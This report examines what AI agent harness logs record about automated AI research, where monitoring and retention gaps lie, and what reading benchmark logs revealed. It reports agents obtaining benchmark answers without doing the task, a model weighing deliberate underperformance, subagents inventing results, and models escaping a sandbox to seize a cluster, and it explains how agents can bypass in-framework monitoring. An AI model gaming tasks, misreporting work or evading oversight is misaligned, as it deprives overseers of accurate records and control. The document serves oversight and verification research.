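# What the records kept by AI agent frameworks show about automated AI research, and what they miss

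## How an AI research agent works and where its records are made

Automated AI research uses AI systems to do part of the work of developing and improving AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into four stages: coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments (mostly writing and debugging code and assembling data), running the experiments, and analyzing the results. A researcher may ask a language model for hypotheses and do everything else without AI, or may give all four stages to a team of AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes many actions in pursuit of a goal instead of answering once.

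The software that runs such agents records the commands they issue, the code they write and the experiments they start, as they happen. Human researchers don't leave such detailed records, and Chan and colleagues list these logs as one way automation could make AI research easier to oversee. This benefit depends on the logs being complete and accurate, and the company that does the research usually also controls the software that writes them.

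A small, well-known example is *autoresearch*, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A language model edits a Python script that trains a small model for five minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU). If a score on held-out data improves, the edit stays; if not, the language model tries something else. The survey in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) includes a more ambitious system, AI Scientist-v2, which generates ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. Three of its papers entered double-blind review.

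People still choose much of the direction. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that current systems are good at proposing variations, editing code and running jobs, but much weaker at deciding which line of work to drop. An agent's record may not show why an experiment was run, because people may have discussed the reason in a meeting or a chat and given the agent only the resulting instruction.

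### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. A program called the harness, also known as a scaffold or agent framework, runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

Suppose the task is to find out whether a lower learning rate helps a small model. The harness first sends the model its context, which consists of general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and of the agent's permissions, and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. Codex's general-purpose tool is a command shell, and a call to it contains a command, a working directory and a time limit.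 The first call might print the training script. The harness runs the command, appends both the call and its output to the conversation, and queries the model again. The next call changes a line of the script, and the one after that runs it. When the final loss appears in the output, the model can compare it with the earlier loss and either try another setting or report to the user. Bolin notes that a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

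An agent's commands should run in a sandbox, an isolated machine, container or process that limits which files and networks the agent's code can reach. Sandboxes vary in how much they cover. In Codex, the sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. So one agent's calls can take effect in several places, some beyond the harness's control.

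For the call that started the training script, the harness has only the command and the text that came back. In between, the script may have read a hundred files, started other programs or opened a network connection, and none of that passes through the loop. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for watching agents from outside, gives this as its main criticism of monitoring inside the framework, since an agent can bypass such monitoring with one shell command.

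A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items meant to represent what came before. Late in a long run, the model is therefore working from a condensed version of its own history. A harness that kept only the current context would lose the early steps, so a usable record has to be a separate file that keeps each step after Codex condenses the conversation.

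### Several agents and experiments on other machines

Larger projects need an orchestrator, the part of a harness that starts several agents, divides the work among them and collects their results. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 were asked to find better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Each copy had its own sandbox, and all shared a forum for findings and a store for code. In its technical account, Anthropic adds that staff launched and monitored the work from a dashboard, and that the agents submitted their predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. Anyone who wants to trace one idea needs more than one agent's file, because the idea may have started in one sandbox, been shared on the forum and been tested from another sandbox, with the score computed on a server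 that none of the agents controlled.

Agents can also have different jobs. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon ran Karpathy's design on its book recommendations for twelve weeks, with more than 220 experiments across two systems. In the more expensive system, a Researcher agent writes a complete training script, and a Code Fixer repairs likely faults before the script runs. A Criticizer proposes a new direction only when the best score has barely moved over the last five rounds. The system keeps a new script only if its score beats the best so far by a set margin.

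Substantial training runs don't fit in the sandbox where an agent edits its code, so the agent launches an experiment by submitting a job to a cluster scheduler or another machine. In the pipeline of *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), for example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran the experiments on Modal, a cloud provider. Launches vary widely in size. One round of Amazon's expensive system took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs, while one round of the cheap system took 6 to 52 minutes on a single GPU, at roughly 1/760 of the cost. In either case, the harness can record the submission and whatever the agent later reads back, but the job writes its own logs elsewhere.

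### Where a data center could record the work

There are six places to look, and it is easiest to start with the hardware.

Accelerator-level logging means recording activity on or at accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that do the heavy arithmetic of training and running models. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine built-in counters once a second: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer. The counters give no access to code, model weights or training data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the counters also depend on software the operator controls, so an operator could report made-up values. They propose instead a probe around the chip's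 power cables, which an auditor could own and which samples the current millions of times a second. *Minos* (2026), a study of shared computing clusters rather than AI governance, shows that a language model draws power differently while it processes a prompt and while it writes the answer. But a power trace can at best identify the type of computation, so two training runs with the same structure could look alike even if one tests a new idea and the other repeats an old result.

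Each accelerator sits in a server with ordinary processors and an operating system. The core of that system, the kernel, handles every request to start a program, open a file or connect to a network. A recorder in the kernel can list all these requests, including those a script makes without a tool call, but it does not record the reasons for them. Zheng and colleagues remark that the list would look the same whether the agent was running an ordinary data analysis or, after an attacker had hijacked it, harmful code.

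A network tap can copy traffic or take fingerprints of it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would put a device at the data center's boundary, just inside where encryption of outside traffic ends. It would store a cryptographic hash of everything that enters or leaves, and an auditor could later demand the matching content. If the operator also encrypts its internal links, the device captures encrypted data, which the auditor can read only if the operator has kept the keys. Work whose results never leave the building produces no traffic at this boundary. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider covering such work with taps between the accelerators, though they expect the strongest versions to need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

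Requests to a model usually pass through a model-serving gateway, the service between the harnesses and the machines that run the model. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, including earlier tool calls and outputs, so whoever runs the gateway could reconstruct most of a session without the harness's help. The gateway may also hold reasoning that the harness cannot read. Bolin explains that Codex receives the model's reasoning as a summary plus an encrypted block, which OpenAI's server can decrypt. But the gateway receives a command's output only as the harness sends it, so if the harness altered the output first, the gateway's log would contain the altered version. Some customers also have agreements under which OpenAI keeps none of their data.

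The job scheduler queues work and assigns it to machines. Its log can include the account that submitted a job, the command, the number of accelerators, the start and end times, and whether the job failed. A 15-hour job on several GPUs would stand out in the log, but thirty short experiments that an agent ran one after another on a machine it had already reserved could appear as a single entry.

The harness is at the top, and its record can combine the task, the model's stated reasons, the code, the launch and the reported result, in order and across all the agents that an orchestrator started. The gateway's record is nearly as complete for a single conversation, but it doesn't directly show what happened between requests. Unlike a power trace, the harness record is easy to interpret but hard for an outsider to trust, because the developer's own software produces it.

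### Why anyone wants these records

Engineers want these records for debugging. In one run of the Amazon project, eleven experiments in a row failed because the scoring program hit a ten-minute time limit, and nobody noticed until a person stepped in. In another case, a fault in the code sent 70 million pieces of text to one GPU for more than ten hours while the others sat idle. Chandran and colleagues also found an agent that tested a training length of 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its written instructions ruled that out. An accelerator log might have exposed the idle GPUs, but someone had to read what the agent had tried before to discover that it was repeating a known failure.

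Others want to measure the share of AI research that agents now do. Developers have begun to publish figures on this, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) discusses measures such as the share of code that agents write and the number of agent-workdays per human workday. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes indicators of whether staff still understand the work, which is harder to measure. Many of these indicators require transcripts of sessions between staff and agents. Most need data that only the developer has and are still untried, although the paper does report its review metrics for open-source AI projects. It also warns that a stable reading is not evidence of good comprehension.

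Investigators need records after something goes wrong. In July 2026, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the model host Hugging Face. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, cites the episode in a report arguing for more transparency about automated research. The report starts from a letter, also written in July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

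A limit of that kind would need checking, which is the most demanding use of the records. The verifier, an outside party that checks whether a developer keeps to a rule or agreement, cannot rely on the developer's word. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogs 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on AI research. One is to require developers to keep auditable records and hand them over on request. He considers this easier to introduce than resident auditors but weaker as evidence.

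Monitoring chips alone would not be enough to detect forbidden research. Scher cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 accelerators provide. A rule that applied only to very large runs would miss experiments of that size. Scher also doubts that a classifier of chip activity could enforce most realistic definitions of forbidden research, since permitted and forbidden work can involve the same kind of computation. The verifier needs to know what an experiment was for, and so has to look for evidence closer to the harness, where the developer has the most control over what gets recorded.

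The evidence has to show what someone can learn from a harness record that they could not learn from any other record in the data center. It also has to show what harness records leave out, either because the work ran where the harness does not record it or because whoever controls the software kept it out.

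## What a record of an agent's research contains

A harness record can connect an experiment to its purpose only if the harness writes the right entries and keeps enough of each. Specifications, product documentation and source code give a fair picture of which entries current harnesses can write, but they describe how the software should behave, not what it recorded in a particular run.

### One experiment, entry by entry

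Suppose a researcher asks an agent to improve the learning-rate schedule of a small language model. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, and the schedule changes that rate during a run. The agent reads a paper, edits the training code, runs a unit test (an automatic check of one piece of code) and launches twenty short training runs. It keeps the run with the lowest validation loss, which is the model's error on text held back from training. A shortened record of this invented session could look like this:

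| Entry | Kind | Shortened content | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | Find a schedule with a lower validation loss than the current one, in at most twenty runs | The task |
| 2 | Tool call and result | Open `schedules.pdf`; 14 pages of text | A possible source of the idea |
| 3 | Model's message | "The paper holds the rate flat and lowers it only near the end. That may beat our gradual decay." | **Hypothesis** |
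| 4 | Tool call and result | Edit `schedule.py`; 18 lines differ | **Code change** |
| 5 | Tool call and result | Run the unit test; 6 checks pass | Whether the new function works |
| 6 | Tool call and result | Write `sweep.yaml`; 4 peak rates × 5 decay lengths, one random seed | **Configuration** |
| 7 | Tool call and result | Submit `sweep.sh` as 20 jobs; "Submitted batch job 48213" | The launch |
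| 8 | Tool call and result | Read the final losses; lowest 3.381 (run 13), current schedule 3.402, two runs failed | **Result** |
| 9 | Model's message | "Run 13 is the best. I'll make it the default." | **Decision** |
| 10 | Tool call and result | Commit the new default to the code repository | The decision taking effect |

The hypothesis and the decision appear only in the model's own messages. Without entry 3, a reader could tell from the edit that the agent had tried a new schedule, but not why it expected an improvement. Even with entry 3, the only evidence that the idea came from the paper is the model's own statement. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on tracing what agents do, distinguishes links between steps that the harness logs as it runs from links that the agent merely declares. A model can cite a passage it did not use, or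 act on something it never mentions. The records of the code change, the configuration and the launch are more reliable, because the harness itself carried out those tool calls.

A reader needs the losses from all the runs to judge the result. The agent tried each setting once and picked the one with the lowest loss, so some of the 0.021 improvement may be luck. With the full output behind entry 8, a reader can check whether similar settings also did well. This isn't possible from the final code alone, which shows only the chosen setting and not the nineteen that the agent discarded.

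### From the tool call to the training jobs

Besides the harness, two kinds of software keep their own records of the launch in entry 7.

One is the job scheduler. Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, gives each submission a job number and uses it to identify the job in its log. In the example, the log would list twenty short jobs under job 48213, two of which failed. It would not contain the hypothesis or the losses, and it would contain the configuration only if someone had put it in the command.

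Another source is an experiment tracker, a database to which a training script reports its settings and scores. A tracker such as MLflow can store each run's peak learning rate, decay length and whole loss curve under an identifier. It is often a better source for configurations and results than the harness record, which may contain only the final numbers that the agent chose to print. But the tracker stores only the values that the training script reports, and the agent can edit that script.

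A tracker may also get its data from the harness. MLflow describes such a connection with Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). During an evaluation, Inspect triggers hooks, which are points where outside code can run, and these pass events to MLflow. The second copy is convenient for a developer, but a verifier can't treat it as an independent account of the run, because an event that never triggers a hook will be missing from MLflow too.

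In the simplest arrangement, only the job number in the submit command's output links job 48213 to the agent. The scheduler records the user account, but several agents may share an account with each other or with the person who started them. A developer could give each agent its own account, or have the harness write the session's identifier into the name of every job and the tags of every tracked run. A reader could then start from a job in the scheduler's list and find the conversation behind it. With only the command's output, a reader has to start from the conversation to find the job, and can't tell who submitted a job that no surviving conversation mentions.

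### Five formats

Current formats differ most in how much of the text they keep. Claude Code saves a record close to the table above. It writes a full log of each session to a text file on the user's machine, with one structured record per line (Willison, 2025). According to *Claude Code Transcript Format*, an unofficial description, each line includes a type, a unique identifier, the identifier of the preceding message, the session, the time, the working directory, the software version and the current code branch. A tool result also includes an error flag and the identifier of the call that produced it, so a reader can match the reply in entry 7 to the right command.

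Pearce, in *Anatomy of a Claude Code session*, points to entries in the file that hold snapshots of other files, and infers that Claude Code uses them to restore earlier versions of the code. If he is right, a reader could compare `schedule.py` before and after the edit without access to the repository. Glama's *Claude Code Data Sources* notes that subagents, which the main agent starts to do part of a task, have separate files that refer back to the parent session. Someone who copied only the main file could miss the subagents' work. These accounts come from users rather than Anthropic, and a new version of Claude Code could make them out of date.

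Inspect's log format comes from a government institute and has official documentation, but it belongs to one framework and is not a standard. For every model call, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists fields for the messages sent, the available tools, the generation settings, the output, any retries and errors, and the raw call to the model's interface. A reader of the example could therefore check how much of the paper was in the model's input when it proposed the new schedule. Another field records whether the answer came from a cache of earlier answers. This helps in comparing records, because a cached answer needs no new request and so would leave no entry at a model-serving gateway. The model calls belong to samples, the individual test items of an evaluation, and UK AISI describes a log that combines the samples with the evaluation's status, task and model settings.

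*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes dividing a record into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers the functions the agent's program calls, with their start, end and duration. The cognitive surface covers prompts, answers and any reasoning the model exposes. The contextual surface covers traffic with outside systems such as websites, databases and file stores. In the example, the model's explanation of the new schedule would be a cognitive entry, and the function that submitted the jobs would be an operational one. If the agent had downloaded the paper, the download would be a contextual entry. All entries share a time, an identifier and a reference to the run they belong to, so a reader can recombine the three surfaces. AgentTrace is research software from the University of California, Berkeley. The paper describes its design but doesn't report any test of how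 much of an agent's activity it captures, and the survey by Wang and colleagues lists it as a workshop poster.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for following a request through many pieces of software. It records each request as a trace made up of spans, where each span is one timed operation with a link to the operation that caused it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the names of the fields in a span about a model. It requires the type of operation and the provider, requires the conversation's identifier and the requested model's name where available, and recommends token counts, the temperature setting and the reason the model stopped. Each tool call gets a separate span with the tool's name and a call identifier. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, points out that older tracing conventions covered web requests and database queries but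 not starting an agent, which the new conventions cover.

Many companies already use OpenTelemetry for other software, so these conventions are probably the most likely basis for a shared format. They are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry marks them as "Development", and Boyu Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August.

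The fifth format, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that expires in February 2027 unless renewed, and not an adopted standard. It lists twelve mandatory fields, including the agent, its version, the session, the type of action, the outcome and whether the record was made before or after the action. The seven types of action include tool calls, tool responses, decisions and delegation to another agent. If an agent splits its work into parallel paths, each path needs its own session, which the parent's record must name. That rule would help when an orchestrator starts many agents at once.

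Sharif designed the format to protect private data, so it forbids raw inputs and outputs and stores hashes of them instead. A hash is a short code computed from the content. Someone who has the original command can compute its hash and confirm a match, but nobody can turn the hash back into the command. A developer that wants to keep the text has to store it in a separate system. A verifier who received only the example's audit trail would know that the agent had made seven successful shell calls, but would learn almost nothing about learning rates.

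The launch in entry 7 would look quite different in the five formats.

| Format | What it keeps of the launch by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Code session file | The command and the reply, including the job number |
| Inspect log | The command and the reply, as part of the messages sent to the model |
| AgentTrace | The function's name, its duration, and summaries of the command and the reply |
| OpenTelemetry span | The tool's name, a call identifier and the duration |
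| Sharif's draft | The tool's name, the outcome, and hashes of the command and the reply |

### What the developer can leave out

A format sets out what a record may contain, but whoever runs the harness decides which parts to fill in. The documentation describes many ways to record less.

Some actions are missing from the record because nobody has instrumented the code, that is, added instructions that report what it does. OpenTelemetry warns that applications often run tools directly, and asks developers to instrument by hand whatever the automatic libraries miss. If a developer gives AgentTrace a list of functions to follow, it follows only those. Gaps can also be accidental. UK AISI's list of changes to Inspect includes a fix to "prevent agent commands from bypassing transcript recording and output checks", so at least one version of this evaluation harness allowed some commands to run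 without a proper entry. The list does not give the number of affected runs, if there were any.

The default settings matter more in practice, because many users never change them. OpenTelemetry advises against recording instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, since they are large and often sensitive. The arguments and results of tool calls are also opt-in. With these defaults, the record of the learning-rate session would contain only the model calls with their token counts and the seven tool calls with their names and durations. It would omit the hypothesis, the code change, the configuration, the losses and the decision. It would also omit the job number, which was part of a tool result, and so lose the link to the scheduler's record.

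A developer who does opt in can still shorten or filter the messages. OpenTelemetry also allows for a hook that can change the messages before the software saves them, in which case the span should contain the changed version. Companies have good reasons to do this, such as removing passwords, but an outside reader may see a conversation that looks complete and differs from the one that took place.

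Tracing systems can also save space by sampling, which means keeping only some of the spans. Under OpenTelemetry, details such as the operation, provider and model name should be supplied when a span begins so that the sampling rule can use them. A developer could therefore keep every call to one model and drop most calls to another. Sampling does little harm to an estimate of average response time, but it is a serious problem for someone checking whether a particular experiment took place, because a missing span may mean that the experiment never happened or that the rule discarded the span. Storing the content separately can reduce the problem, since the hook that uploads it should run even when the sampling rule drops the span.

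Long sessions can also lose detail because Claude Code, like Codex, condenses the conversation when it nears the limit of the context window. According to brewpirate's *How Sessions Work*, another unofficial guide, Claude Code then writes a summary entry and continues from the shortened history. If that happened between entries 8 and 9, the model might choose its setting from a sentence about the twenty runs instead of the twenty losses. A reader needs both the full and the shortened history to see what the model based its choice on. OpenClaw, a personal assistant built on an AI agent, offers one way to keep both. According to its documentation, a reset gives the model a fresh history but leaves the earlier rows of the transcript in the database.

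Reasoning is harder to capture than messages because many models reason in text that the provider does not fully release, as with Codex. AlSayyad and colleagues record reasoning only when the model's answer contains a marked section for it, and otherwise leave the answer unchanged. A frontier developer runs its own models and could store their full reasoning, so a verifier could reasonably ask it for text that an ordinary customer's harness never receives.

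Anthropic states that Claude Code keeps its local session files for 30 days by default. Willison, who had accumulated 379 megabytes of them, calls the deletion "nasty" and gives a setting that postpones it for 274 years. Recent versions keep sessions from the desktop application indefinitely unless the user or the organization sets a limit, and one mode of the program skips the clean-up. Two researchers in the same building could therefore have histories of very different lengths without intending it. Under the 30-day default, a verifier who came every three months would find about two-thirds of the period's records gone.

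The provider may not keep its copy any longer. Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days as well, and some enterprise customers can arrange for it to keep none. Sharif's draft recommends keeping the hashes at least twelve months for systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk and six months for others, but the hashes are of little use if the developer has deleted the text they refer to.

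Finally, a user can turn some records off. brewpirate's *Sessions Overview* lists a Claude Code option called `--no-session-persistence`, which, going by its name, stops the program from saving the session. When a user recovers a log after Inspect crashes, UK AISI offers an option to leave out the transcript of events to make the file smaller. AgentTrace can lose records without anyone turning them off, because its designers decided that a logging failure should never stop the agent. That is sensible for a business that depends on the agent, but a system built for verification might need to stop the agent when logging fails.

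Cost, privacy or convenience can explain nearly all of these choices. A thin record is therefore weak evidence that a developer is hiding something, although a developer could use standard settings to do so. A verifier would at least need to know which settings applied to each session. Sharif would partly meet this need by having the first entry of each session contain a hash of the configuration, a list of the enabled tools and a statement of whether the agent or an independent component is writing the record. At the lower of his trust levels, however, the agent may write its own record, including this first entry.

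### The fullest capture, and the lack of a common format

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, an agent-auditing tool that keeps the most complete record in any of these sources. TRACE is built on an open-source harness called Pi and is unrelated to AgentTrace. It saves the system prompt, the complete context before every model call, the exact request sent to the provider, and all tool definitions and tool calls. It also tracks each stored memory about the user from selection to insertion into the conversation, and records changes to files in the agent's workspace. Because providers can change the model behind a name, it records both the model the researcher requested and the one the provider reported. The agent cannot access the logging component.

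For the learning-rate session, this would fill several of the gaps described above. The saved context would show whether the model had the whole paper or a summary of it. The record of file changes could reveal an edit to `schedule.py` even if the agent made it with a shell command instead of the editing tool. The records would still not cover the twenty training runs, because those would take place on a cluster, outside the workspace.

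Hagar used TRACE to study a question far from AI research: whether memories about a user affect the sources that an agent cites on the 2026 US midterm elections. Hagar ran 3,000 trials with six models. The agents had two tools, a search function with fixed results and a function that opened saved pages, and neither used the network. Hagar also turned off the condensing of long conversations. The study shows that a researcher who controls the harness and wants a full record can get one for short, contained tasks. It doesn't test whether this is also possible when many agents work for weeks with access to a cluster.

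There is also no common format for such a record. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and name the lack of unified schemas as a central open problem. They conclude that "few schemas" bring together reasoning, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory, messages between agents, intermediate claims, final answers and changes in the outside world. None of the 25 benchmark entries in their catalog captures all of these. They also found that the descriptions of existing tracing systems do not show that the record is protected against later changes. The review may have missed a better format, because it started from fifteen chosen works and followed citations from there. About a quarter of the works reviewed were preprints without peer review.

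Even formats with the same content can be hard to combine. In a forum post titled *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, a user of Vercel's AI software complains that it stores the model's input under `ai.prompt.messages`, while OpenTelemetry calls it `gen_ai.input.messages`. An analysis tool written for one name needs an adapter to read the other. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, gives its customers instructions for translating such names, with Claude Code as an example. But translation can't restore a tool result that one developer saved and another did not, so a verifier comparing two laboratories would first have to find out whether a difference between their records came from the research or from the logging.

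## What has been learned by reading agent records

So far, the people who have read agent records most closely were testing AI systems, not enforcing rules about them. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks, and its result is usually the share of tasks the agent passed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this number can mislead badly unless someone also reads the logs to see how the agent reached its answers.

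They read hundreds of logs from public benchmarks and leaderboards, sorted the problems they found into types, and compared these with reports from organizations that test frontier models, such as METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI. Their definition of a log includes the tool calls, everything the agent received at the start, the model's reasoning where available, the final answer, and how the benchmark graded it.

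### Scores that looked different after someone read the logs

Some agents scored well without doing the task. In a cybersecurity test, agents found the answers in blog posts. In a test of fixing software bugs, agents looked up a later version of the code that already contained the fix. In the case closest to AI research, an agent was supposed to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the paper's scripts, but it read some text files instead. Its answer would have looked like a successful replication. A scheduler's log might have shown that no job had run, but only the harness record would also show where the agent got the figure.

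Some agents scored lower than they could have. Transluce, a research organization, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. METR found a scoring bug that had led it to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks. UK AISI found that some models had refused to carry out a cyberattack and that these refusals had been scored as inability. Other behavior has no effect on the score. For example, OpenAI's model o3 considered in its reasoning whether to underperform on purpose, then answered honestly.

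Kirgis and colleagues' own case study uses τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and a second model plays the customer. The usual measure is the share of tasks that an agent would pass five times out of five. The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then read the logs and judged whether each failure was the agent's fault, and people checked every task by hand. The researchers found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an expected answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading, such as a tool for cabin upgrades that changed only the price.

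When the researchers removed the 25 faulty tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. If both averages weight tasks equally, the models scored only about 1.6% on the removed tasks. Removing tasks that nearly every model fails will raise any average, so the increase alone is weak evidence that the tasks were faulty. The better evidence is the specific fault that the researchers identified in each task, which they could not have found from the scores.

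The study also shows how far a model can be trusted to do the reading. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, of which the human check confirmed 23, and it missed two faulty tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which 24 were confirmed, and missed one. About a third of GPT-5's flags were false alarms. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other, as a team at Amazon that had checked the same benchmark by hand reached the same verdict as the study's human check on only 41 of the 50 tasks. A verifier with millions of transcripts could use a model to pick out the suspect ones, but would need people to examine those.

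How accurately agent records must be read depends on the purpose. Kirgis and colleagues point out that someone looking for a rare, serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, should mainly worry about missing one, because people can quickly dismiss false alarms. Someone estimating how often a behavior occurs has to keep both misses and false alarms low. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) makes choosing a purpose the first step. Its example is a test of 40 hacking challenges, where the first purpose was to check that the test itself had worked.

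In either case, the reader needs a sufficiently complete log. To decide whether an agent cheated, for example, the reader needs the full instructions it received, which can come from the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider. Kirgis and colleagues say that missing context of this kind is the most common obstacle.

### Two research projects that ended in rejection

Benchmark tasks are short and have a correct answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by several of the same researchers, studies longer projects without a correct answer. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, gave each question to an agent, and asked the original paper's authors to review the paper the agent wrote. One question was whether one can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The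 other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data, such as TabPFN, becomes less accurate on new data.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. For each project it had six days, $3,000 of model usage, a GPU budget, a virtual machine and web access. The researchers later read the raw model calls and all the code the agents committed, and kept a list of every human intervention.

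These records show unusually clearly who did what. Human researchers formulated the questions and helped set the budgets. The agents reviewed the literature, proposed hypotheses, wrote the code, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote the papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, an agent found the cause and fixed it. People intervened three times, to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable version of the papers. None of these interventions contributed a research idea. This would be hard to establish from the finished papers or a scheduler's log.

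The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality traits, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre" and thought the agent had settled on its results after the fact. Viet Nguyen objected mainly that the other paper concluded no signal from inside the model could work, when the agent had only tried a few that failed. Both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow. They were more impressed by the literature reviews, and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

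The logs help explain how reasonable first ideas led to poor papers. In the personality project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when a quick test of its first method had given some positive results. In the other project, the agent used small experiments to rule out six approaches within fourteen hours, and did not change course in the more than four days that remained. A subagent acting as a conference referee never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review. It raised many of the points the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

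Both agents also left more than half of their model budget unspent. The logs show that they checked the remaining budget frequently, so they knew how much they had left.

The researchers looked for signs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better, and found none. They did find five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had instructions to check its subagents' work, caught all five before they reached the papers. Someone reading only the final papers would not know about these errors, or that the papers' honesty depended on that check.

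The cause of the agents' poor judgment is much less certain. The study's coauthors had the same logs and still disagree on whether it was a lack of creativity, poor reasoning or premature commitment to one idea. The harness may also have contributed. The OpenClaw bug crashed sessions, and after the patch each such failure instead caused a reset that lost much of the agent's context. This happened 14 times in one project and five times in the other. The researchers doubt that the resets mattered much, since the two papers had similar weaknesses despite the different number of resets. They also repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent spent its $3,000 in little more than two days and produced another negative result from experiments that were too small.

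The study covered only two questions and five runs, two of them pilots, so it can't establish how good agents are at research in general. Stronger models have also appeared since. The team acknowledges that it may have more readily noticed the failures it expected, and several of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team has released logs, reviews and code so that others can check its reading, but the detailed logs of the TabPFN project remain private because the original paper is not yet public.

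### Working out which step used which

In both studies, people and language models had to work through long logs that list events in chronological order. Neighboring entries in such a log may be unrelated, while a result may depend on a file the agent wrote three days earlier. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that turns such a log into a dependency graph after the run, without changes to the harness.

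The prototype first goes through the result of each tool call and collects anything that could identify an output, such as a filename, a web address or an ID. If a later call mentions one of these identifiers, the system draws a link. In the paper's notation, output $e_j$ has a set of identifiers $K(e_j)$, and the system links it to a later action $a_i$ if

$$K(e_j) \cap \mathrm{refs}(c_i.\mathrm{args}) \neq \emptyset, \quad j < i,$$

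where the second set contains everything that the arguments of call $c_i$ refer to. The condition $j < i$ means that a step can only depend on earlier ones.

Many dependencies leave no exact match, so the system also looks for weaker signs, such as a number or column name that appears in an earlier result and a later argument, and treats these as candidates. A language model then proposes corrections to the graph. The system accepts only corrections that are consistent with the order of events and refer to entries that exist. It labels exact links, candidates and the model's corrections separately, so a reader can tell how much evidence supports each.

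In the learning-rate session from the previous section, the launch returned job number 48213. If the agent later asked for the losses by that job number, the system would find an exact link from the launch to the result. The settings are harder to link to the twenty runs. The agent wrote them to `sweep.yaml` and then submitted `sweep.sh`. If the script opened `sweep.yaml` by itself, the submit command would not mention that file, and exact matching would miss the link. The link from the paper to the new schedule would be a candidate at best, since it rests on similar words in the paper and the code.

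Wu and colleagues demonstrate the system on a physics problem. The graph makes it easy to see that the agent calculates one constant from several independent quantities, then uses it in two further calculations. They also merge the graphs of several attempts at a genetics task. The lower-scoring attempts contained extra calls off the main path. A merged graph could be useful for automated AI research, where an orchestrator may start dozens of agents on variations of the same idea.

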